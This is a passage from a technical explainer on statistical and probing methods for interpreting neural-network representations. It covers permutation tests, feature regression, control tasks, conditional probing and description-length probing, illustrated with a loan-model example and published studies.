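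Variance partitioning produces 2^m − 1 parts for m groups of features, which is more than four million for the 22 groups in one of Dupré la Tour and colleagues' examples. They propose the product measure instead. In ordinary regression on the training data, it multiplies each standardised coefficient by the feature's correlation with the outcome, and the products add up to R². They extend the measure to held-out data. But the product measure is a poor substitute for the gain over the label. It gives the label a share of 1 and the two flags 0 for the "exactly one flag" dimension, because neither flag correlates with the dimension by itself.

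Regularisation can also inflate the features' apparent contribution. Analysts with many predictors often use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to limit overfitting. If the penalty also shrinks the label's coefficient, the features can account for part of the label's effect. Suppose the penalty halves the label's coefficient when the label is the only predictor. For a dimension that copies the label, R² is then 0.75 with the label alone and 0.83 after adding a and b under the same penalty, although the gain should be zero. Banded ridge regression, which gives each group of predictors its own penalty, avoids this if the label's penalty is close to zero.

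### What a linear fit misses

A linear regression adds up the effects of its predictors, so it can miss a dimension that depends on a combination of them. If a dimension is 1 exactly when a and c differ, a regression on the label, a, b and c has an R² of 0. Adding the product a × c as a predictor raises the R² to 1.

Such interactions occur in language models. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk". For each word in each role, they averaged the model's internal vectors and split the average into four terms:

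average = overall mean + word effect + role effect + interaction

The interaction is what is specific to "walk" as a verb, beyond what the verb shares with the noun "walk" and with other verbs. In the deepest layers of six models, it accounted for about 10% to 25% of the variation among these averages, more than the role effect (4% to 8%). A regression on word and role alone would capture none of the variation due to the interaction.

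What remained of the vectors also contained information about grammatical role. Houghton and colleagues removed the word effect and the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a probe to distinguish each word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probe was right 94% of the time for the largest Pythia model they tested, compared with 50% for guessing. An analyst who looked only at the role effect would have greatly underestimated how much the vectors depend on grammatical role.

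More flexible regressions can detect interactions between features, but each still predicts only one learned dimension. They would therefore not detect the information in the scrambled version of Explanation 2, where a can be recovered only from the two bits together. Each bit equals 1 with probability one half whatever the value of a, so no regression of either bit on the input features can do better than chance. The analyst would have to regress the product of the bits, or some other combination of them, on the input features.

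### Shuffling the residuals

Even when the features add nothing, their estimated gain in a finite sample will rarely be exactly zero. The analyst therefore needs to test the significance of a feature's effect with the label and other predictors held fixed. Shuffling the dimension across all cases won't work because the outcome also depends on the other predictors, as *Permutation tests for experimental data* explains.

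David Freedman and David Lane proposed a solution in 1983, which Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) describe in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*. To test whether a affects D, with a set of control variables Z held fixed:

1. Regress D on Z and a, and record a test statistic for a.
2. Regress D on Z alone, and keep the predictions and the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values).
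3. Shuffle the residuals across cases and add them back to the predictions. The new outcomes keep their relation to Z but lose any further relation to a.
4. Regress the new outcomes on Z and a, and record the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of all the statistics, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

The statistic should be the t-value, the coefficient divided by its standard error. Winkler and colleagues advise against the raw coefficient because its variance depends on the noise and on how strongly *a* correlates with the controls.

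The p-value is approximate because the residuals come from estimated coefficients and are not fully exchangeable. Unequal noise makes the approximation worse. Suppose a label copy uses many phrases for refusals and a single phrase for approvals. All its nonzero residuals then belong to refused applicants, but shuffling would give some of them to approved applicants. Shuffling only within each predicted label solves this problem. If the label is the only control, this is identical to the label-preserving shuffle. The Freedman-Lane method is more useful for continuous controls such as confidence.

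Winkler and colleagues compared several permutation methods in 1,536 simulated scenarios. Freedman-Lane and a method named after Smith kept false positives closest to the intended 5%. At worst, they were too cautious or slightly exceeded the target. Newer tests offer guarantees for finite samples but have limitations. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reviews one that is exact but needs more than 19 cases per control variable at the 5% level. Another, PALMRT, needs only two per control variable, but its guarantee allows false positives at up to twice the chosen rate. Li and colleagues prove that this factor of two cannot be improved for their version of the test without further assumptions. In their simulations with 300 cases and 100 controls, however, a nominal 5% test produced false positives less than 1% of the time, so it may miss many real effects.

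### A 2026 study that used the method

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) used the Freedman-Lane method to test whether a learned quantity adds anything to a simple property of the data. Guan trained separate classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, and used their weights to divide each timeline into states. A classifier trained in one period did better on another period if both were in the same state. But periods in the same state also had similar mixes of classes and were close together in time, so those two facts alone might have explained the better performance.

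The test held both controls fixed. On the Reddit data, sharing a state still raised the performance score (macro F1, adjusted for the difficulty of the test period) by 0.0375 (p < 0.0001). On the Yelp data, the coefficient was −0.0003, but the test for a *positive* effect gave p = 0.0234 because most coefficients from the shuffled data were even lower. Guan attributes this to the overlap between the states and the two controls. The shuffle may also have contributed, since it moved residuals only between pairs of periods that were equally far apart, which preserved any nonlinear effect of the time between periods.

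The Yelp result is therefore weak evidence that the states add anything. Both p-values may also be too small, because the test treats pairs of periods as exchangeable even though many pairs share a period. Each of the 35 Reddit periods appears in 68 of the 1,190 ordered pairs, so one unusual period affects many data points.

### Testing hundreds of dimensions

Internal vectors often have hundreds of dimensions. If an analyst tests 768 dimensions at the 5% level and none carries anything beyond the label, about 38 will appear significant by chance. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) gives the probability of at least one false positive in m independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the significance level. For 768 tests at the 5% level, this probability is practically 1.

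The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/768 = 0.000065. A permutation test needs at least 15,359 shuffles to reach a p-value that low. Winkler and colleagues describe a method that needs no more shuffles than a test of one dimension. The analyst applies each shuffle to all the dimensions at once, which preserves the correlations between them, and records the largest statistic from each shuffle. The analyst then compares every original statistic with these maxima.

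Often the analyst only wants to know whether the vector as a whole just copies the label. One way to test this is to compare the largest statistic from the original data with the largest statistic from each shuffle. Hemerik calls this kind of test a global test, because its null hypothesis is that all the individual null hypotheses are true.

### When single coordinates are arbitrary

Individual dimensions often have no meaning of their own, although testing them one by one assumes that they do. If the next layer of a network only multiplies the vector by a matrix, you could rotate the vector and adjust the matrix to match without changing any output. The original and rotated coordinates therefore describe the model equally well.

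A vector could have two coordinates, one that copies the label Ŷ and one that reports the feature a. Their gains from the features are 0 and 2/3. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (Ŷ + a)/√2 and (Ŷ − a)/√2, whose gains are 0.24 and 0.89. Neither new coordinate is a copy of the label, although the vector holds the same information.

One remedy is to pool the coordinates by adding up their explained variances and dividing by their total variance. The pooled gain is 0.38 both before and after the rotation. But a coordinate with a very large variance can dominate the total, and language models tend to have a few such dimensions. Houghton and colleagues therefore divided each dimension by its standard deviation. This keeps a few dimensions from determining the result, but makes it depend on the choice of coordinates again.

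Canonical correlation analysis avoids both problems. It finds the combination of learned dimensions that correlates most strongly with some combination of features, and rotating or stretching the vector doesn't change the result. A test that holds the label fixed treats it as a control variable. *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* warns that removing the effect of the controls from both sets of variables and then shuffling gives invalid results, and it proposes a corrected procedure.

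### The Encoding Probe

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, May 2026) applies feature regression to models of speech and text. Its method is called the Encoding Probe, after the encoding models that neuroscientists use to predict brain activity from features of a stimulus. The name is unrelated to encoding explanations.

Probe accuracies for different properties are hard to compare, which motivated their study. In wav2vec2, a speech model trained on unlabelled audio, a probe identified the speaker with up to 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) and the speech sound, or phone, with up to 70.3%. The two tasks differ in number of classes and difficulty, so we can't tell from these figures which property influences the model's vectors more.

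Shen and colleagues studied three versions of wav2vec2: the original, one trained further to transcribe speech, and one trained further to identify speakers. They also studied BERT. Their predictors came in five sets:

- **Acoustics:** 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness.
- **Phonetics:** the probability of each phone at that moment.
- **Speaker:** which person is talking.
- **Syntax:** part of speech, grammatical relation, position in the sentence and similar features.
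- **Lexicon:** a fixed 100-number vector for each word, from the fastText system.

One hundred hours of recorded audiobooks yielded about 230,000 examples for the speech models and 180,000 for BERT. For each layer, Shen and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to predict the model's vector from all the relevant feature sets. They then removed one set, refitted the regression, and measured that set's unique share as the rise in unexplained variance, 1 − R², on held-out data.

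In the original model and the transcription model, removing acoustic or phonetic features reduced the explained variance more than removing speaker features. In the last four layers of the speaker-identification model, by contrast, the full set of features explained most of the variance, but removing speaker features left almost all of it unexplained. Removing acoustic or phonetic features from that set hardly changed the result.

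| Version of wav2vec2 | What a probe can recover | What the Encoding Probe shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original, last layer | Speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy, phone with 46.3% | Acoustics contributes more than the speaker |
| Transcription, top layers | Speaker, better than the baseline | The speaker contributes very little |
| Speaker identification, top layers | Phone, better than the baseline | Phonetics contributes almost nothing |

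The last row comes close to the question of label copies, because the speaker is the class that this model learned to predict. Once the regression includes the speaker, the other features explain almost nothing more, as they would for a label copy. Yet a probe can still recover something about the phone. (The regression used the true speaker, not the predicted one, so the comparison is not exact.)

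Both results can be true because R² depends on variance, while a probe can amplify a weak signal. Suppose one coordinate of a vector is ten times the predicted label and another is 0.1*a*. The pooled gain from the features is below 0.0001, but a probe can recover *a* every time. A small gain in pooled R² therefore doesn't show that a vector only copies the label.

The language experiments addressed the worry that a probe for grammar might only be recognising words. This is plausible because fastText vectors alone predict a word's part of speech with 62.8% accuracy. In BERT and the two speech models tested, removing the lexical features increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic features did, but removing the syntactic features still increased it when the lexical features were present. The models' vectors therefore vary with syntax in ways that the fastText vectors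 don't explain, though a richer set of word features might explain more of that variation. Conditional probing also controls for word identity, but it predicts a chosen property from the vector and doesn't measure how much of the vector's variance that property explains.

Shen and colleagues checked whether their results came merely from using fewer predictors after each removal. Shuffling a feature set across examples, which keeps the number of predictors the same, gave nearly the same results as removing it. But the size of a feature set did matter. When they compressed the lexical vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, the lexical contribution in the original wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value. With ten numbers, it fell to about 29%. They acknowledge that this makes rankings of different feature sets less reliable than comparisons of the same set across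 models.

They also describe the method as "observational rather than interventional". It measures how a model's vectors vary with features of the input, but cannot establish what role those features play in the model's computations.

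## What a linear probe can show about a representation

Unlike feature regression, a linear probe can pick up a property that accounts for very little of a vector's variation. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the loan model's internal vector holds a, the record of a missed payment. The experimenter freezes the model, runs it on applicants with a known payment history and saves the vector h for each. The probe learns a weight for every number in h, plus a constant w₀, and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

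P(a = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + w₀))

The experimenter then scores the probe on applicants who were not in its training data. If its predictions of a are better than a suitable baseline's, a linear probe can decode a from h. Most disputes about probes are about what that baseline should be.

### Why researchers use linear probes

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. If a property depends on a complicated combination of inputs, a linear probe can read it only if the model has already computed most of that combination, whereas a larger probe might compute it itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, credit Alain and Bengio with bringing linear probes to computer vision in 2016. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure a network's temperature at many places at once. Hewitt and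 Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, because the result depends on the probe's own ability as well as on the representation.

The design of current language models is another reason to use a linear probe. Most are transformers, in which each block begins by rescaling the vector it receives and multiplying it by a matrix of weights. The final vector passes through one more matrix, which gives a score for every possible next word. A property that a linear probe can read is therefore in a form that the next block could extract in its first step.

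Many researchers go further and assume that networks generally represent features as directions in vector space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Several counterexamples contradict the strong version, while the weak version is hard to refute. According to the survey, the main proofs of linear structure apply only to a model's last layer. Results for intermediate layers vary with the feature. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for instance, researchers found a linear representation of relations that texts mention often, such as a country and its capital, but not of rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. A successful probe is therefore evidence only about the property, layer and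 dataset tested.

Even with that limit, probes have found many kinds of information in model activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe what researchers found between 2016 and 2019. They add that drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network requires care.

### More dimensions than cases

If a representation h has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe on it has 4,097 adjustable values, counting the constant. Fitting n cases exactly means solving n equations of the form w·hᵢ + w₀ = yᵢ. If n is at most 4,097 and no vector hᵢ is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to 1, the equations have a solution for any answers yᵢ. The probe could therefore reach 100% accuracy on its training data even if every answer had been chosen by coin toss. Even with 8,194 points and random yes/no labels, a probe of this size has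 a 50% chance of separating the two classes perfectly, by a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

Only a probe's accuracy on held-out cases, not on its training data, counts as evidence, and the experimenter has to split the data with care. If one applicant applied five times, all five forms belong on the same side of the split, because separating them can inflate the score. In a small balanced dataset, a probe with nothing real to find can also score below 50%. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true and five false. If the training set happens to get all five true ones and three of the false ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong.

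Shuffling the answers and refitting the probe shows how accurate the probe can be on held-out data by chance. Ridge regression makes this fast, because its held-out predictions are a matrix multiplied by the answers, and shuffling the answers doesn't change the matrix. In a test in *Excess Separability* with vectors of 2,048 numbers, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after 6.5 seconds of preparation. Refitting the probe each time would have taken nearly two hours.

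### Probes that recognise words

A probe can also achieve high held-out accuracy by memorising labels if the same items appear in both the training and test data. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from the model's vector for that word. "Table" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that learns to map the vector for "table" to "noun" will usually be right in new sentences, even if the vector holds no information about grammar.

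Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text labelled with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "table" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. They drew the random tags in the same proportions as the real ones to keep the two tasks similar. The language model could not have learned these random tags in training, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is again the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

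They tested vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with a linear probe and with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can combine inputs nonlinearly.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
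| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. The large MLP is nearly as accurate on the random tags as on real grammar, so its 97.3% on the real task is little evidence of what ELMo's vectors hold. The linear probe memorises less, but its 71.2% on the random tags still reflects a lot of memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was then the usual way to restrain one, did not help, but limiting the probe to ten dimensions did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

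Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily recognise a word from the first layer, which is closer to the raw words, and use the word's identity as a clue to its part of speech.

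### A vector that holds only the verdict

A probe can score well on a property only because the property correlates with the predicted label, and neither held-out data nor control tasks rule this out. Suppose the loan model's vector holds only Ŷ. A probe for *a* learns to output 0 for approvals and 1 for refusals, and is right for 75% of new applicants. In a control task that assigns each applicant a random answer, the same probe is right about 50% of the time. Its selectivity is 25 points, even though the vector contains no information about *a* beyond the predicted label.

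Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, corrects this if the predicted label serves as the baseline:

1. Fit a probe for a on the label alone, with zeros in place of the vector, so that both probes have the same number of weights.
2. Fit another probe on the label and the vector together.
3. Compare their prediction errors on held-out cases, in bits.

| What the vector holds | Accuracy from the vector alone | From the label alone | From both | Bits about a beyond the label |
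|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted label | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.689 |
| Whether exactly one flag is 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.189 |
| c, whether the applicant applied online | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The third row shows why the second probe needs both the vector and the label as inputs. "Exactly one flag" is useless for predicting a on its own, but it becomes informative when combined with a refusal, because a refused applicant without exactly one flag must have both flags. If an experimenter fitted separate probes to the vector and the label and subtracted one score from the other, they would wrongly conclude that the vector is worse than nothing. The vector in the last row isn't a copy of the label either, but a probe for a can't detect that.

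In a linear probe, the label only adds a constant to the weighted sum, so the probe weighs the vector the same way whatever the label is. If the vector stores the value of a differently for approvals and refusals, the experimenter should fit a separate probe within each predicted label. Among refused applicants, always guessing that a is 1 is right two thirds of the time, so the probe for that group must be more accurate than that.

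### When two sets of cases differ on the surface

Sometimes a probe is used to tell which of two groups a case belongs to, and the groups also differ in ways unrelated to what is being tested. *Excess Separability* examines probes used to detect contamination, meaning that a model saw a test's questions during training. The probe has to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model never saw, and any difference in topic, date or style between the two sets will help it do so.

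An earlier probe of this kind reached an AUROC of 69.8% on Wikipedia texts, where 50% is chance, but the texts in the training data were older than the others. Other researchers found that a classifier with no access to the model could do well on sets divided by date. The earlier probe scored only 54.0% and 51.9% on models that developers had deliberately contaminated, where both groups of questions came from the same dataset.

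*Excess Separability* therefore compares the probe with a nuisance baseline, a second probe that uses only features unrelated to memorisation. These include averaged word vectors that the model has not yet processed, short strings of characters, text length, punctuation, and word probabilities from an unrelated model. Simply subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's is unreliable. In simulations, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 99% when the number of baseline features grew from 96 to 1,200. A baseline with more features has more weights to estimate from the same data, so its accuracy drops and the difference between the two probes grows.

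The study's solution is to compare layers instead. It gives each layer a weight, with all the weights summing to zero, and adds up the weighted accuracies. Any constant baseline then cancels:

Σ wₗ(Aₗ − A_baseline) = Σ wₗAₗ

Here Aₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer l. Surface differences may become easier or harder to read in deeper layers, so the study also subtracts the pattern found in a placebo comparison between two groups of reference questions that differ on the surface.

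On real models, this correction was noisier than the chance variation it was tested against, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times as large. An experimenter who subtracts an estimated baseline has to count the error in that estimate too. When the test allowed for it, the study's only significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745, and the study found no evidence of contamination.

The study also records its vectors before the answer to a question appears in the model's input. The same precaution matters when checking for label copies, because a vector saved after the loan model has written "refused" will hold the verdict, which is by then part of the model's input.

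Linear probes can easily detect differences between groups. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested five networks that turn recordings of brain activity into vectors. For every network, a linear probe could identify from the vectors which of two datasets a recording came from, with a perfect AUROC of 1.000. With shuffled dataset labels, the score fell to about 0.5. If one hospital supplies most of the patients with dementia and another supplies most of the healthy ones, a probe for dementia could succeed by detecting which hospital a recording came from.

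### Networks that nobody has trained

A linear probe can do well on a network with random weights. Random layers transform their input but rarely destroy the information in it, and the probe can recover some of that information. Its accuracy on an untrained network with the same architecture therefore shows how much of its success on the trained network comes from the input and the architecture alone.

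Li, Cotterell and Sachan made this comparison for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Hewitt and Liang made it for ELMo, and Zare made it for REVE, one of the brain-recording networks.

| Network | Task and score | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, second layer | Part of speech, accuracy | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-2 | Part of speech, accuracy | 89.56% | 38.84% |
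| REVE | Diagnosing dementia or mild impairment, AUROC | 0.570 | 0.667 |
| REVE | Detecting seizures, AUROC | 0.793 | 0.691 |

The two language models differ so much partly because Hewitt and Liang randomised only the layers that combine words into sentences. Their untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, which contain most of what a probe needs to predict part of speech. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, but the linear probe still scored 38.84%, about three times the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag.

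The trained REVE network did better than a random one on the seizure task but worse on the diagnosis task. The seizure result is good evidence that training added something useful. However, simple handcrafted features reached 0.739 on that task, and the confidence interval for REVE's advantage over them just included zero. On the diagnosis task, simple features scored 0.734 and beat all five networks.

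Equal probe accuracy on a trained and an untrained network does not prove that training added nothing. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied on recognising words, and that the probe on the trained one must have used something else.

### The case for using the strongest probe

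Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a good probe should be a weak one. Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data can't add information to it. If a model computes the vectors R from a sentence S, and T is a property such as part of speech, then

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

The vectors can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence they are computed from. In a model such as BERT they don't contain less either, so the amount is known before anyone fits a probe. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that extracts grammar from a representation and one that learns grammar itself. A probe's errors can only cause an underestimate of the information present, so the experimenter should choose the most accurate probe available, however complex.

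Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. On such a task, a lookup table with no learned weights does as well as any probe by returning the tag each word had in training and guessing the most common tag for new words. If 3% of the test words are new and the most common tag covers 13% of words, the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4%. Probes that are bad at this kind of memorising get higher selectivity scores, even though remembering words is part of knowing a language.

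Hewitt and Liang noticed that the MLP probe often mistook names such as "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals, apparently because it combined the final "s" of "Systems" with signs that the word was a name. They suspected that a flexible probe learns distinctions that aren't in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP made fewer errors overall than the linear probe, so a weaker probe is more likely to mislead.

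"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes replacing control tasks with a measure of how many bits of information about a linguistic property T a representation R adds to a simpler control, such as the word alone. It proves that this gain equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | control), so the method is closely related to conditional probing. The measured gains were small. With strong probes, BERT's vectors beat simple word vectors on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. BERT did better on grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but its largest gain, in English, was about 12% of the total uncertainty about the relation.

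Probes are still useful even though the theorem by Pimentel and colleagues is correct. They conclude that research should turn to ease of extraction, which they leave undefined. Usable information is one way to define it, for a stated family of readers. A linear probe is a good choice for testing what the model's next layer could extract in one step. The strongest probe is better for testing whether an explanation could help any reader at all.

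### A probe that breaks the control task

Control tasks also assume that the random tags are unrelated to the representation, so a probe's success on them should depend only on the probe. Li and colleagues tested this assumption.

One probing method uses no separate classifier. It turns each probing task into a question for GPT-2 and trains a prefix, a series of artificial word vectors placed before the question, so that the model gives the right answer. GPT-2's own weights stay frozen.

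| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three methods, but it looks best when the methods are tested on an untrained network, because it barely beats guessing there and so seems to learn almost nothing by itself. Accuracy on random tags also fell sharply for all three methods when they used the untrained network, so it must depend on the representation as well as the probe. A trained model makes words easy to recognise, which helps any method memorise random tags.

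Selectivity is still informative for comparing several probes on the same vectors, but a difference in selectivity between two models has more than one explanation. The prefix is not a straightforward replacement for a linear probe, because it acts inside the model and changes what the later layers compute. Its success shows that the model can be steered to produce the answer, but not that any particular vector encodes the property.

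### Counting bits instead of errors

Two vectors can give the same final accuracy although the probe learned quickly from one and slowly from the other. Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020, takes this into account. It asks how many bits it would take to send the correct answers to someone who already has the vectors. One version works in blocks:

1. Send the first block of answers without any help. Each yes/no answer costs 1 bit.
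2. Train a probe on the answers sent so far. The receiver can train an identical one.
3. Use the probe's predictions to compress the next block. An answer to which it gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every answer has been sent, and add up the cost.

Suppose we split 1,600 applicants into blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800, and probes on two different vectors both eventually reach 0.1 bits per answer.

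| Block | Cost per answer, vector 1 | Cost per answer, vector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Next 200 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Next 400 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Last 800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total bits** | **250** | **570** |

A probe trained on most of the data would perform equally well on both vectors, but the description length shows that the property is much easier to extract from the first.

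This measure needs no random tags, but it penalises memorising for a similar reason. A rule such as "this direction means a missed payment" takes few examples to learn, while a list of words and their tags needs at least one example for each word. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this account. When they trained their part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences, selectivity rose with little loss of accuracy. They also cite earlier work in which trained and untrained networks did almost equally well on part of speech, but the trained networks did better once the probe had less training data.

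Description length does not correct for the predicted label. If a representation only copies the label, a probe for *a* soon needs just 0.689 bits per answer instead of 1, and this reduction can be mistaken for evidence of content beyond the label. To prevent this, the experimenter has to give the label to both the sender and the receiver from the start.

### Designs in which nothing repeats

A control task can detect memorising only if the same items appear in both the training and test sets. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that a control task would therefore be uninformative in their study. They asked language models how often a letter appears in a word, and trained linear probes to predict the count from the models' vectors. No test word appeared in the probe's training set, so memorising the training words would not help a probe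 on the test. If the counts were random, every probe would score at chance, whether or not it tended to memorise.

The probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers when given the vector at the end of the word. The accuracy of the models' own answers, for counts of one, two or three, was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

The argument about control tasks is sound, and it applies to most tests of explanations, since each loan application usually appears only once. But keeping the training and test words separate doesn't exclude every shortcut. "Banana" could be in the training set and "bananas" in the test set. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that could decode only a word's length would beat chance. A baseline given the length, as in conditional probing, would show how much length matters.

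### What a failed probe shows

The scrambled version of Explanation 2 showed that a linear probe can fail on a property that is present. There, a was the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The same failure occurs if a vector consists of just a and b, and a linear probe tries to output 1 for exactly one flag. Its weighted sum would have to satisfy four conditions:

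- No flags: w₀ < 0
- Only a: w₁ + w₀ > 0
- Only b: w₂ + w₀ > 0
- Both: w₁ + w₂ + w₀ < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ > 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ < 0. These can't both be true, so no linear probe gets all four cases right.

A linear probe may also fail because the experimenter tested for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. When researchers instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. An XOR-like rule links the two properties: a piece is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. The network had stored the simpler property,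 whose piece it was, and the first probes tested for a combination of that property and the color of the player to move.

Some networks appear to store a word's position in concentric layers, which a linear probe can't tell apart because no flat boundary separates an inner ring from an outer one. In some language models, the days of the week lie on a circle. This contradicts the idea that each feature has one direction, but a linear probe could still tell the days apart, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others.

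### Exclusive or in language models

Representing two bits separately doesn't make their XOR readable by a linear probe, but a probe that does find the XOR is doubtful evidence that the model computed it for a purpose. In experiments with the language model LLaMA-2-13B, the inputs were true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, each beginning with "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe on the vector at the final full stop could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of two things was true: that the name was Alice, and that the statement was negated. The model has no obvious use for this combination, and other arbitrary pairs of features gave similar results.

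The model need not have computed the XOR deliberately. For two bits,

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

so a linear probe needs only a, b and some number in the vector that reacts differently when both are 1. If the model represents negation slightly differently after "Alice" than after "Bob", that is enough. The effect did not survive when the model's weights were shuffled, so it seems to depend on something that the model learned. It also isn't equally strong everywhere. A similar test on another model, with names and product reviews, gave accuracies above 90% for the separate features but no more than 75% for their XOR.

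Readable XORs create a risk for ordinary probes as well. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe for truth using only statements without negation. In that data, "true" and "true XOR negated" always agree, so the probe has no reason to prefer one to the other and will use both. Write truth as t = +1 or −1, and let k be the strength of the XOR signal compared with the truth signal. A probe that weights each signal by its strength produces these scores:

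- Without negation: t + k²t = (1 + k²)t
- With negation, where the XOR signal changes sign: t − k²t = (1 − k²)t

If the XOR signal is as strong as the truth signal, k is 1 and the score on negated statements is zero, so the probe does no better than chance on them. If k is 0.3, the score is 91% of what the truth signal alone would give, and the probe still works. In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR signals were weaker than the basic ones. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

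A probe for the loan model that is trained only on online applications may likewise fail on paper ones, even if a has nothing to do with how people apply. Even if a probe can read "exactly one flag" from the vector, the model may not count flags.

The controls an experimenter needs therefore depend on the claim:

| Claim | Controls needed | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the property | Held-out cases unrelated to the training cases; the best guess without the vector; shuffled answers | Where the probe's success comes from |
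| The probe did not simply memorise items | A control task if items recur, or separate items in training and test; description length | That no surface clue, such as word length, gave the answer away |
| Training put the property in a readable form | The same probe on an untrained network | That the model needed the property for its task |
| The vector holds more than the predicted label | Conditional probing with the label, and if necessary confidence, as the baseline | That the extra content affected the decision |
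| Two groups differ in more than surface features | A nuisance baseline, including the error in estimating it; groups matched in advance | That the list of surface features was complete |
| The vector lacks the property | Stronger probes, other layers and other definitions of the property | That no reader could recover it |

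## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A successful probe shows that an internal vector holds a property, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the loan model's vector consists of a, b and c, where c records whether the applicant applied online, and its last layer refuses anyone for whom a + b is at least 1. A linear probe recovers c every time, yet changing c would never change a decision. Another model could have identical vectors but refuse whenever a + c is at least 1, and every probe would get the same score on both models.

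Some researchers therefore accept only intervention as evidence of use. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that showing the model uses what a probe reads takes an intervention, "not another measurement of the same representation". Brain imaging has the same problem. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) points out that classifiers aren't designed to track causes and work just as well when they predict a cause from its effect.

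### Properties the task did not need

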